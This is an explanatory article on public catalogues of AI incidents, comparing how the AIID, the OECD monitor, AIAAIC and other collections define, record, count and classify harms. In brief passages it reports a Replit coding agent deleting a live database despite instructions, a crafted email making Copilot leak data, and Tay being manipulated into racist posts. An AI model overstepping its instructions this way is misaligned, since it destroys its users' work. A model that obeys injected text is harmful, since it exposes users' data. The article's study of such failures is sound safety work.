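# Catalogues of AI failures: attacks, noise and bias as recurring patterns, and the requirements drawn from them

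## What counts as an AI failure, and what are the three patterns?

A catalogue of AI failures is a public collection of documented cases in which an AI system harmed someone, nearly did so, or was used to do harm. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database (AIID), includes a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a "flash crash" in a financial market, and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person. Its founders cite American registers of aviation and road accidents as precedents, since engineers who can look up past accidents may avoid repeating them.

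Two other collections are widely used. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news coverage. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, independent resource. All three collections record "incidents", but their definitions of the word differ slightly.

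### Why an accurate model can still fail badly

Many of the systems in these catalogues use machine learning. Developers collect examples instead of writing rules, and pair each example with the right answer. For instance, they might pair a photograph of a mole with a doctor's diagnosis. A training program runs each example through the model, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this many times. Training for language models starts in much the same way, with the next piece of a text as the right answer. The developers then test the model on examples not used in training, and the share it gets right is its accuracy. Generalisation is the ability to do well on data from outside the training set.

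Accuracy is an average, so it can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose a hypothetical model classifies 10,000 skin images and gets 95.2% of them right. If it is right on 98% of the 9,000 images of light skin but only 70% of the 1,000 images of dark skin, patients with dark skin face an error rate fifteen times as high. Accuracy also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm.

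Developers also usually draw test examples from the same source as the training data, so a good score is much stronger evidence of how the model performs on data from that source than of how it performs at a clinic with a different camera. Ordinary test sets contain no inputs designed to fool the model, yet an attacker needs only one that works.

Researchers had noticed this well before the catalogues grew large. Jeannette Wing (2020), a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in her essay *Trustworthy AI* that the machine learning community treated accuracy as a "gold standard". In a survey with the same main title, Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) at the Chinese retailer JD.com called accuracy "far from sufficient" as a measure of whether people should trust a system.

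### Incidents, hazards and near misses

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or, under some definitions, near harm. A *hazard* is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet. A *near miss* is an event that almost caused harm.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the AIID's editors a test for whether an AI system is "implicated" in a harm: would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without the system? The system need not be the only or main cause, but it must have contributed to the harm. If a company's AI programme exposes employee data because of ordinary lax access controls, the AIID leaves the case out. An entry does not establish that the system's developer broke the law.

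A *report* is one document about an incident, usually a news article, and one incident can have many reports. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later opens an investigation. The regulator's notice is added to the existing incident record, so the number of incidents stays the same.

*Misuse* means using a working AI system to do harm, against its developer's intentions, as when a fraudster clones a relative's voice to ask for money. An *attack* is a deliberate attempt to make the system itself behave wrongly or leak information, as when someone manipulates a customer-support chatbot into handing over another person's account. The distinction is not always clear, and Atherton and McGregor treat misuse, failure and security as "analytical aids" that may overlap in a single record.

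### Three definitions, one invented event

The catalogues part ways mainly over near misses and over which technologies qualify.

| Catalogue | What it calls an incident | Where a near miss goes | Technology covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Incident | AI systems, including the people and workflows around them |
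| OECD monitor | An event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to a listed harm | Hazard | Systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs |
| AIAAIC | A sudden, publicly known emergency, crisis, loss or disruption that has done harm or could do so | Incident, on the current wording | AI, other algorithms and automation |

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists as harms injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or of laws that protect them, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm falls under health, and hate speech and disinformation fall under rights. In the paper's definitions, "use" includes misuse, whether intentional or not. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies the same definitions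 to the live database.

The wording of AIAAIC's definition of an incident has varied. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quotes a version that doesn't mention potential harm, while Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote one that does. Both versions require publicity, so an event that nobody hears about is not an incident under AIAAIC's definition, whereas for the AIID and the OECD it would be an unrecorded incident. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from speech generators, describes four kinds of AIAAIC entry: systems, incidents, issues and data.

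Suppose a driverless airport shuttle fails to detect a woman stepping off the kerb. A stranger pulls her back and nobody is hurt. The shuttle keeps going, and a local newspaper reports the incident.

The AIID counts this as an incident because the shuttle helped create a chain of events that could easily have injured her, and something outside the system interrupted it. The OECD counts it as a hazard. Perset and Aranda explicitly classify near misses as hazards, so anyone who filters the OECD's monitor for incidents will not see it. AIAAIC would probably call it an incident, though an editor would have to decide whether one averted collision amounts to an "emergency".

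Small changes to the story change which definitions cover it. If the stranger is too slow and the woman breaks her wrist, all three do. If the shuttle's own emergency brake stops it in time, the AIID usually excludes the event because a built-in safeguard worked as designed, but the failed detection might still count as a hazard under the OECD's definition. If the shuttle is replaced by a gate that closes on a fixed timer, only AIAAIC clearly covers the event, because it includes plain automation.

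The AIID's rule about safeguards can be hard to apply. Suppose a hospital's software recommends ten times the right dose and a pharmacist catches the error. The AIID counts human operators and organisational workflows as part of an AI system, but editors could defend treating the pharmacist either as a safeguard that worked or as someone outside the system who intervened. Their choice decides whether the event is an incident.

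The OECD and the AIID differ over training data as well as near misses. Perset and Aranda accept that developing a system can do harm before anyone uses it, and give the example of training a model on proprietary information in breach of copyright. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to log an event merely because somebody collected data for AI training. A dispute over training data could therefore meet the OECD's definition but not the AIID's.

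Anyone who combines the catalogues has to settle these questions first. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled all three in *Whose Risks Count?*, but first screened the OECD's records to check that harm had occurred. For measuring harm, the OECD's separation of incidents from hazards seems the better design, because *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that users can display either kind or both, so near misses remain available to learn from. That advantage depends on sorting the cases correctly. Sidhu and colleagues still list two open problems: where a near miss ends and a realised incident begins, and whether repeats of one failure count once or many times. Laws that require companies to report incidents use even narrower definitions.

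### Attack, noise and bias

The grouping of failures into three patterns goes back to the opening of Wing's essay, which gives an example of each:

- Attack: graffiti on a stop sign led an image classifier to decide that it was not a stop sign.
- Noise: a disturbance added to the image of a benign skin lesion led a classifier to call it malignant.
- Bias: risk assessment tools in US courts, which help judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, were biased against Black people.

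Wing's essay describes AI systems as "brittle and unfair" and does not formally classify failures into these three patterns. It gives the sign and the lesion as evidence of brittleness, and the court tools, along with recruiting software biased against women, as evidence of unfairness. Splitting brittleness into attack and noise is still useful because the two call for different defences: an attacker will look for a way around a defence, whereas noise such as fog doesn't adapt to it.

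The lesion is an awkward example of noise, though. Wing took it from a 2019 article by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues about adversarial attacks on medical systems, and the researchers had computed the disturbance to deceive the classifier. Noise usually means something accidental, such as blur, glare, static or a typing error. The example does show how little an image has to change before the classifier's answer changes. The sign and the lesion also both came from research demonstrations. Under the AIID's present rules, a demonstration without real-world harm is an "issue", meaning a hazard that could still lead to harm, so of Wing's three examples only the court tools concern harm to people from a system in use.

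Wing responded to these failures with a list of properties that a trustworthy system should have. Some came from "trustworthy computing", a research programme that grew out of a 1999 report by the US National Academies and covered qualities such as reliability, security and privacy. Wing added several more for AI. Accuracy is how well a system does on new data compared with the data used to train and test it, which is close to what others call generalisation. Robustness concerns how sensitive the outcome is to a change in the input. Fairness means that outcomes are unbiased, and researchers have measured it in several ways from the start, some of them incompatible.

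Wing also wanted proof that a system had a given property, and borrowed the method from formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The usual statement is M ⊨ P: program M satisfies property P, typically for every possible input. For a learned model Wing proposed

D, M ⊨ P

where D describes the data on which the property has to hold. The extra term is there because nobody expects a model to work on all conceivable data. For robustness, D might contain every image within a fixed distance of the original or, more usefully, every rotated or darkened version of it. For fairness, it might contain all applicant pools similar to the one that a hiring tool learned from.

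D is hard to specify because, as Wing saw, it includes data nobody has seen yet. Whoever specifies it has to make assumptions, quite possibly the same ones used to build the model, and any mistake in those would also affect the proof. What belongs in D also depends on the task. Software that spots cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but software that inspects new cars at the factory should detect it.

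Li and colleagues arranged similar material into a fuller scheme, placing robustness and generalisation among the technical requirements and fairness among the ethical ones. In their survey, robustness includes handling conditions that the training data lacked, such as night or rain for a car trained on sunny roads. It also includes resisting attacks that alter an input when the model makes its decision or plant doctored examples in the training data, and coping when a car's laser sensor picks up beams from other vehicles.

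The failures match the requirements only loosely. Attacks correspond to robustness and bias to fairness, but noise and unfamiliar conditions fall under both robustness and generalisation, an overlap that Li and colleagues acknowledge. Both works organised research findings and principles, and neither was meant to measure how often each failure occurs in the world. The AIID's 2026 guide has since added vocabulary for AI agents, coding assistants and synthetic media, none of which appears in Wing's examples.

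### What makes a failure high-stakes

A misread photograph in a holiday album and a misread scan in a hospital can have the same technical cause. Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions on which harms differ, and three of them explain most of the difference between these two cases. The first is severity, and their "serious" incidents include deaths and grave harm to health. The second is reversibility, since a death, unlike an account suspension, can't be undone. The third is scale, which matters particularly with AI because many organisations may run the same model, so one flaw produces the same wrong answer in all of them. Perset and Aranda allow that many small incidents could add up to a serious one, but they set no universal threshold and leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

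Their list omits whether the person affected can contest the result, which probably belongs there. Li and colleagues observe that rejected loan applicants want to know why a model turned them down and what they could do to qualify. If the lender had the wrong income on file, an applicant who is told only of the refusal won't know to correct it, and a correctable error becomes permanent in practice. The same is true for a defendant who is given a risk score without reasons.

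A catalogue can include low-stakes failures. The AIID covers temporary damage to someone's reputation or an unjustified account suspension, but not a routine outage.

### Harms outside the three patterns

Many recorded harms involve no attack, noise or biased prediction. Allmendinger and colleagues describe two from November 2024. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets, which threatened their income and press freedom, though the search engine may have ranked pages exactly as its engineers intended.

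Misuse fits the scheme worst. A voice-cloning tool that handled every accent equally well and coped with bad phone lines would be robust, general and fair, and those qualities would make it more useful to a fraudster. A legal drafting tool that invents a precedent, which a lawyer then files in court, is harder to classify. One could call that poor generalisation, though the lawyer's request may have been ordinary.

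## Who collects AI failures, and how does an event become a record?

On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion cited court cases that an AI system had made up. Opposing lawyers noticed, and on 18 April a senior partner wrote to the judge to apologise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). The press reported the letter three days later. The AI Incident Database recorded the episode as *Incident 1558*, based on three news articles.

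### From a court filing to Incident 1558

Anyone can send the AIID a case. The submitter fills in a form with an article's address, title, author, publication date and full text. Atherton and McGregor treat this step as preserving evidence, so whoever pastes in the text should remove adverts and menus but leave the wording unchanged. The submitter also states whether the article describes an incident or only an issue, and whether the AIID already has a record of the event.

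An editor then checks for five things: a specific event, an identifiable AI system (the exact model can remain unknown), a causal link between the two, harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The motion easily meets these criteria because the firm admitted what had happened. Invented citations become an incident once they reach a consequential legal setting, such as a court filing, but are normally just a product error if somebody corrects them in a private draft in time. Sullivan & Cromwell's second review process also failed, as Mukunda notes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (2026), and there would probably be no Incident 1558 if it had worked.

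Reuters, the New York Times and the Guardian covered the apology, and one record includes all three articles. The record's date is 9 April, the day of the filing. Editors use the date of the harmful event if they can find it, otherwise the date of the first known harm, and a publication date only if they can find neither. Kate Perkins, a volunteer who became an editor in 2022, told the AI Incident Database that finding the first date of harm and the developer can take a lot of time.

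The editor also writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. This record's title begins "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed", which is more cautious than necessary. Under the current guide, editors should state an event directly when the company has admitted it, and the guide's sample title for this case omits "reportedly".

The record lists the alleged deployers as the firm, the partner who wrote the apology, and the general classes "law firms" and "lawyers". Editors include the classes so that a user can find every law firm in the database with one search. The guide defines a deployer as anyone who selected, operated, authorised or used the system, so listing the partner doesn't mean that he typed the prompt. The alleged developer is given only as "generative AI developers". The guide forbids editors to guess at a company from evidence such as a law firm's list of clients.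 The alleged harmed parties include the court, another law firm, the liquidators and the parties to the case.

Outside researchers may later add labels, such as the type of harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page, two annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, classify each incident independently before a peer review. Software generates the labels on the database's *MIT* page. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that CSET's annotators had classified only 214 of about 750 incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that most entries still had only the basic fields.

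### Who does the work

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small American non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). In July 2026 the database's *About* page listed two current incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, who wrote the guide. It credited Atherton with 902 new incidents, roughly three in five of all those in the database, and the next named person with 93. Although the collection is open to everybody, it therefore depends heavily on what one person has time to find and write up.

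The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) recalls that the word "incidents" was chosen for its contents because "accidents" and "failures" left out intentional harm, while "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" aren't events. According to the database's own history, contributors gathered early cases by reading the first three pages of Google results for chosen keywords and left out anything hypothetical or harmless. The numbering follows a cybersecurity precedent, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which gives each known software flaw a permanent identifier. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups that supported the early database, named CVE as one of its models.

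Two other lists from that time are now mainly of historical interest. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published a collection called "AI Fails" in 2020. "Where in the World is AI?" recorded the latitude and longitude of each case, and *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2023) compares its fields with those of the AIID and AIAAIC.

### One incident or many?

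Paeth and colleagues, who work on the AIID and its taxonomies, looked for incidents that are harder to count than a single motion filed on a single day. One was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when such harm can be said to end. The AIID has one record for the whole scandal, though each family could arguably have its own.

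For car crashes, the problem is often missing detail. A regulator may open one investigation into many crashes, and the coverage may not describe each one. Incident 711, for example, concerns an American investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

The AIID calls a repeat a *variant* if it is a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm, and editors can group it under the original incident. The same-system requirement can be hard to meet. Many other lawyers have filed invented citations, but because nobody has identified the tool Sullivan & Cromwell used, an editor can't show that another firm's filing involved the same system. Atherton and McGregor recommend a looser "related incident" link in such cases.

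There are many of these repeats. Mukunda mentions a specialised database of similar incidents that grew from around 90 entries in April 2025 to 1,333 a year later. The AIID, which covers every kind of AI harm, had 1,366 incidents in March 2026 by the count that Krawczyk and colleagues quote, so it must be missing most of the court filings.

The AIID can hold one record for a propaganda campaign and another for a single event within it. For example, it has entries for long-running Russian disinformation efforts and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The 2026 guide allows this when the smaller event has its own date, victim or consequences, among other criteria, and one article may support both records. The guide also warns editors not to create a record for every post or image.

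Researchers who combine catalogues must also decide which records describe the same incident. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model group the records and told it to keep them separate when unsure, because they preferred leaving a duplicate to losing an incident through a wrong merge. That seems right for a collection meant for learning, though it will raise the total.

Harm to society at large is even harder to classify. Incident 348 concerns an allegation that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. No identifiable person was harmed, but Paeth and colleagues defend including such cases because they may be among the most pressing. Under the more restrictive 2026 guide, editors should classify a case as an issue if its source offers only a statistical disparity and no identifiable events. Incident 348 might well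 be classified as an issue if it were submitted today.

### Was it AI at all?

In October 2024 a student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. The AI Incident Database added a record of the attack only in September 2026, after the indictment revealed that he had used ChatGPT while planning it. The entry appeared that month on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. He also bought beef to practise on, and the but-for test is difficult to apply because it is hard to know whether he would have carried out much the same attack without a chatbot.

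Two other September entries concern police officers who reportedly used Flock Safety's licence-plate readers to track women they were involved with. Software reads the plates, but the harm came from officers looking up the results. An editor could reasonably have called this ordinary abuse of a police database, and including it shows how broadly "implicated" can be interpreted.

Editors are sometimes unsure whether a video is synthetic. Atherton and McGregor warn that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state as fact that it is, so editors should attribute the finding to whoever made it. If later reporting undermines the claim, for instance by exposing a forged forensic report, they should revise the record or remove it from the incident collection. Some cases will never be settled. Paeth and colleagues point out that even a company with full access to its own system may have lost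 the logs, and that no log can record what would have happened without the AI.

### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD's monitor has no editor choosing cases one by one. It takes its material from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same happening into "events". The OECD describes what happens next:

1. Software retrieves the events tagged with AI-related terms, about 1,000 a day.
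2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events on the basis of a summary.
3. The models repeat the sorting on each full article, and the most common answer decides the label. If two of an incident's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as harm type, severity and country from three articles by different outlets.
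5. The software finds the ten existing summaries closest in wording and meaning, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD has used this procedure since November 2024. Before that, it used older machine-learning methods. It is now relabelling the earlier entries, so totals for past years may change.

The OECD monitor's entry for the bankruptcy motion is *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026). Its machine-written explanation gives a sensible reason for calling the event an incident: the citations misled the court, so the harm was real and not just potential. The entry is less detailed than the AIID's, listing the industry as "Other" and the affected stakeholder as "Business" without mentioning the liquidators.

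Speed also has a drawback, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. In a September 2026 listing from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, for example, Iowa's plan for spending the money from a settlement with Meta appears as a new incident, although it is a late consequence of harm that the state had already sued over. An AIID editor would normally add that news to the original case.

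Eight of the 17 newest entries in the same listing were labelled hazards, and none of the eight was a near miss. They included a warning from China's security minister, an appeal by the UN's human rights chief and worries about a new Meta product. Two entries dated 12 September appear to describe the same call by the heads of AI companies to slow development.

The monitor also errs in the opposite direction. Researchers showed that AI tools could help match voters in Georgia to their ballots, and the monitor labelled this demonstration an incident, though it would probably be an issue under the AIID's rules. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* also notes that the monitor tends to record composite stories, which are single articles that combine several events.

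The benefit is coverage of more news than two human editors could read. Those 17 entries all came from three days' news and from at least seven countries, including Bosnia and Herzegovina, Mexico and Ukraine.

### AIAAIC's wider net

People select AIAAIC's cases manually. The project publishes them in a spreadsheet that anyone can copy and filter, and that includes a call for volunteers. Its stated scope is "incidents and controversies", so it can include a public dispute over a system even when nobody can identify an injury.

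That breadth is more useful to someone studying why people object to a technology than to an engineer. In Turri and Dzombak's comparison, AIAAIC recorded only the year of an event, while the AIID had fields for start and end dates and for the techniques the system used. The *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used AIAAIC's entries alongside public lists of software flaws, and said that the entries read "like journalism" and the lists "like engineering".

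### Collections that don't rely on the news

Newspapers don't report most software flaws. The analysis just mentioned assembled 6,297 labelled security records from three vulnerability databases, including CVE, compared with 342 records of harm from AIAAIC. A security record usually describes how a flaw works and how to fix it, but may not include whether anyone exploited the flaw.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is meant to do for AI models what CVE does for software in general. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance maintains it from contributors' submissions. One entry concerns a biased program that rates the mood of sentences. Its rating of the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in [country]" changed with the country. Such a flaw can be recorded without a news story about someone it harmed. Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerabilities in AVID, none later than 2023,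 and ten reports, two of them from 2025. (An AVID report is a documented finding about a model, whereas an AIID report is an article.) They add that AVID concentrates on development and doesn't cover systems in operation.

MITRE ATLAS lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, such as corrupting training data, and illustrates them with case studies of real attacks and researchers' exercises. One case study covers Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting racist messages. Tay is also Incident 6 in the AIID, and McGregor uses it as an example of a security incident. ATLAS is useful for learning how an attack works, but it is a poor source on who was harmed.

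The newest collection covers AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email or a command line. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. After they merged duplicates, 487 records remained on 5 September 2026. Each record needs a source the compilers could open and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

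Its most useful feature is that it separates harm from demonstration. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry has both, but counts only the first as realised harm. The route by which each event became public makes a large difference:

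| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records are flaws and demonstrations that rarely hurt anyone. The registry leaves out deepfakes, bias audits and systems that only rank or screen people, so it can't support general claims about discrimination. One curator assigned the labels, and the second reviewer could see those labels while checking them. The compilers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how dangerous agents appear.

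AI developers have evidence that outsiders can't get. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google occasionally publish reports on people they have caught using their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda, and those reports can draw on the users' requests. However, the companies decide which cases to publish, and they can't watch someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. McGregor argues that some of this misuse is also a security failure, because if a hosted model fulfils a request it is supposed to refuse, somebody has got past a safeguard.

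Regulators can compel companies to report. Under an order first issued in June 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, collects reports of certain crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance was active within 30 seconds of the impact. The reports include crashes that no newspaper covered. Companies whose cars automatically transmit data learn of more crashes than those that rely on customers' complaints. A company may also claim that parts of its report are confidential.

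The US Food and Drug Administration similarly gathers reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, which it long published in a database called MAUDE. The reports cover everything from syringes to scanners, so researchers studying AI have to work out which devices contain it. Reporting also depends on someone noticing the failure. If software misses a tumour and the doctor misses it too, nobody may ever connect the later diagnosis with the device.

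### How large are the collections?

| Collection | Who runs it | Source of cases | Inclusion rule | Size | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Harm or near harm with AI implicated | 1,505 incidents (17 June 2026) | Routine outages, errors without consequences |
| AIAAIC | Independent project with volunteers | News and other public sources | Incidents and controversies over AI, algorithms or automation | 2,249 records (17 June 2026) | Anything that stayed private |
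| OECD monitor | OECD | News, through Event Registry | A language model finds that the event fits the OECD's definitions | About 17,629 incidents and hazards (mid-September 2026) | Events outside the news |
| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | Contributors' findings | Weakness in a model, dataset or system | 40 vulnerabilities, 10 reports (2026) | Systems in operation |
| Agent Incident Registry | Kumar and colleagues | 17 kinds of public source | An agent-related event or flaw, with a quotation as evidence | 487 records (5 September 2026) | Deepfakes, bias audits, screening software |

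The AIID and AIAAIC figures come from a research snapshot. By late September the AIID's newest record was number 1697, but this isn't an exact count of incidents because editors sometimes merge two records and retire a number. The AIID had 6,173 reports in May 2026, about four for every incident.

The OECD has by far the most entries, so it dominates any pool that weights entries equally. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD, so 72% of its entries came from the OECD's automatic monitor. The OECD's methodology page is inconsistent about the monitor's pace, giving both about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day.

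The AIID's yearly count rose 55%, from 233 incidents for 2024 to 362 for 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The OECD monitor's monthly figure reached 435 in January 2026, more than the AIID's total for all of 2025. Counts for past years can still grow. One of the police records that the AIID added in September 2026 is based on a 2022 news story, and the guide's dating rules place the Zürich attack in 2024, which adds one more incident to that year.

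## How are the records classified, and what do they show?

Engineers and regulators can't learn much from a rising total until someone sorts the incidents by kind, and researchers have done this in several ways. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, classified a random sample from the AIID and found that most incidents involved unintentional harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which uses a language model to label the whole database, reports that about half of the incidents had an intentional cause. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two classifications use different categories and different rules for doubtful cases.

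### Classifying causes and classifying harms

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that classify why an incident happened from taxonomies that classify the harm it did.

Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), which Pittaras and McGregor published in 2023, classifies the causes of AI failures. An annotator records what the system was meant to do (recognise faces, for instance), which technique it used, and which technical fault made it fail. The annotator also marks each label "known" or "potential", which is useful because news articles seldom explain how a system works internally.

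MIT's causal taxonomy is much coarser. Its three fields record whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the problem arose before or after deployment. The timing field adds little when applied to incidents, since only 2% of them are labeled "pre-deployment", as expected in a database of things that went wrong in use. MIT designed the taxonomy for risks described in the literature, many of which haven't happened.

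CSET, the Georgetown research centre whose annotators label AIID records, distinguishes tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. Its framework also includes categories such as physical health, financial loss and violations of human rights.

MIT also has a domain taxonomy, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Sidhu and colleagues are only partly right to class this as a taxonomy of harm, because "malicious actors" describes who was behind an incident and "failures and limitations" describes a fault, while "discrimination" is closer to a harm. Many incidents therefore belong in two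 domains. If somebody uses a voice generator to spread racist abuse, the incident involves both a malicious actor and toxic content, but the MIT pipeline has to assign it to a single domain.

The tracker rates the severity of harm separately, on a scale adapted from CSET's framework, as Mylius (2025) describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the scale now covers 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten types come from CSET's work, and the tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. One incident can score on several types, so these counts overlap, unlike the domain counts.

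The taxonomy in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), derived from 202 privacy and ethics incidents, includes the responsible entity and the source of disclosure as well as cause and harm. The first two would help a regulator decide whom to question and find out whether companies ever report their own failures.

### One case under five schemes

The British government cancelled thousands of immigrants' visas and deported some of the immigrants because of flawed voice recognition software. They had taken an English test run by ETS, an international testing organisation. ETS used the software to catch impostors who sat the test for several candidates, and two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. That figure alone should have raised doubts about the software, but the reviewers declared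 more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable.

An annotator working from the published definitions might label the case like this:

| Scheme | What it classifies | Plausible labels |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Technical cause | Goal: match voices across recordings. Method: voice recognition. Fault: false matches, underlying reason unknown |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Main cause, intent and timing | AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
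| CSET harm framework | Type of harm | Harm that occurred: financial loss for anyone who lost work along with the visa, possibly a violation of rights |
| MIT domains | Type of risk | Lack of capability or robustness, or else overreliance |
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | How use of the system led to harm | Failure of human oversight, together with AI failure |

Somebody repairing the software would want the GMF labels, and a lawyer seeking compensation would want CSET's. The software raised the false alarms and people confirmed them, but for the MIT causal label the annotator has to pick either "AI" or "human" as the main cause. The annotator also has to pick one MIT domain label, so a count of "overreliance" incidents could look small only because annotators put cases like this one under "lack of capability".

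### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann, a researcher at CSET, avoids this problem by allowing several labels per incident. The categories come from CSET's earlier study of more than 200 AIID incidents, in which annotators traced the chain of events from the use of a system to the harm. Hoffmann looked for recurring patterns in those chains and found six, three of them intentional.

*Harm by design* means the developer built the system for a harmful purpose. The clearest civilian example is a "nudify" app, which turns ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. Hoffmann also includes weapons, which armed forces may use lawfully, and online marketplaces accused of rigging their search results to favour their own products. In cases of *misuse*, only the user intends harm. In 2023, for instance, users of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' commercial voice generator to make hateful recordings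 in celebrities' voices. The last intentional mechanism is an *attack* on the AI system itself, although most attacks in the AIID took place in experiments and hurt nobody.

*AI failure* is the broadest of the unintentional mechanisms, covering errors, malfunctions, degraded performance and biased output. In Arkansas, an algorithm set home care hours for people with disabilities from questionnaire answers, and drastically cut the hours of many people whose condition hadn't changed. It mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, among other conditions, and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

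A *failure of human oversight* occurs when the person who should catch a system's mistakes doesn't. In the visa case, the reviewers probably trusted the machine too much. Fear can also cause this failure, as with NarxCare, an American tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Its maker insists that the score should only inform a doctor's decision, but many states require doctors to consult the tool, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences tend to follow the score, and some patients in severe pain have had trouble getting their medicine.

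*Integration harm*, the least familiar mechanism, occurs when a system works as intended and nobody attacks or misuses it, but it still does damage because of where it is used. Starbucks used software to match staff numbers to predicted customer traffic. Workers' shifts changed constantly and at short notice, and their weekly hours, and so their pay, varied widely. In Chicago, police officers had to answer about 70 alerts a day from ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. A 2024 evaluation found that they then reached emergency callers more slowly and were less likely to arrest anyone when they arrived.

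CSET hadn't chosen its original incidents at random, and the AIID had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore drew a new random sample of 200 incidents to check whether the six mechanisms still applied. AI failure played a part in 89 of the incidents, more than any other mechanism. Given the sample size, the share in the whole database is plausibly between 38% and 51%.

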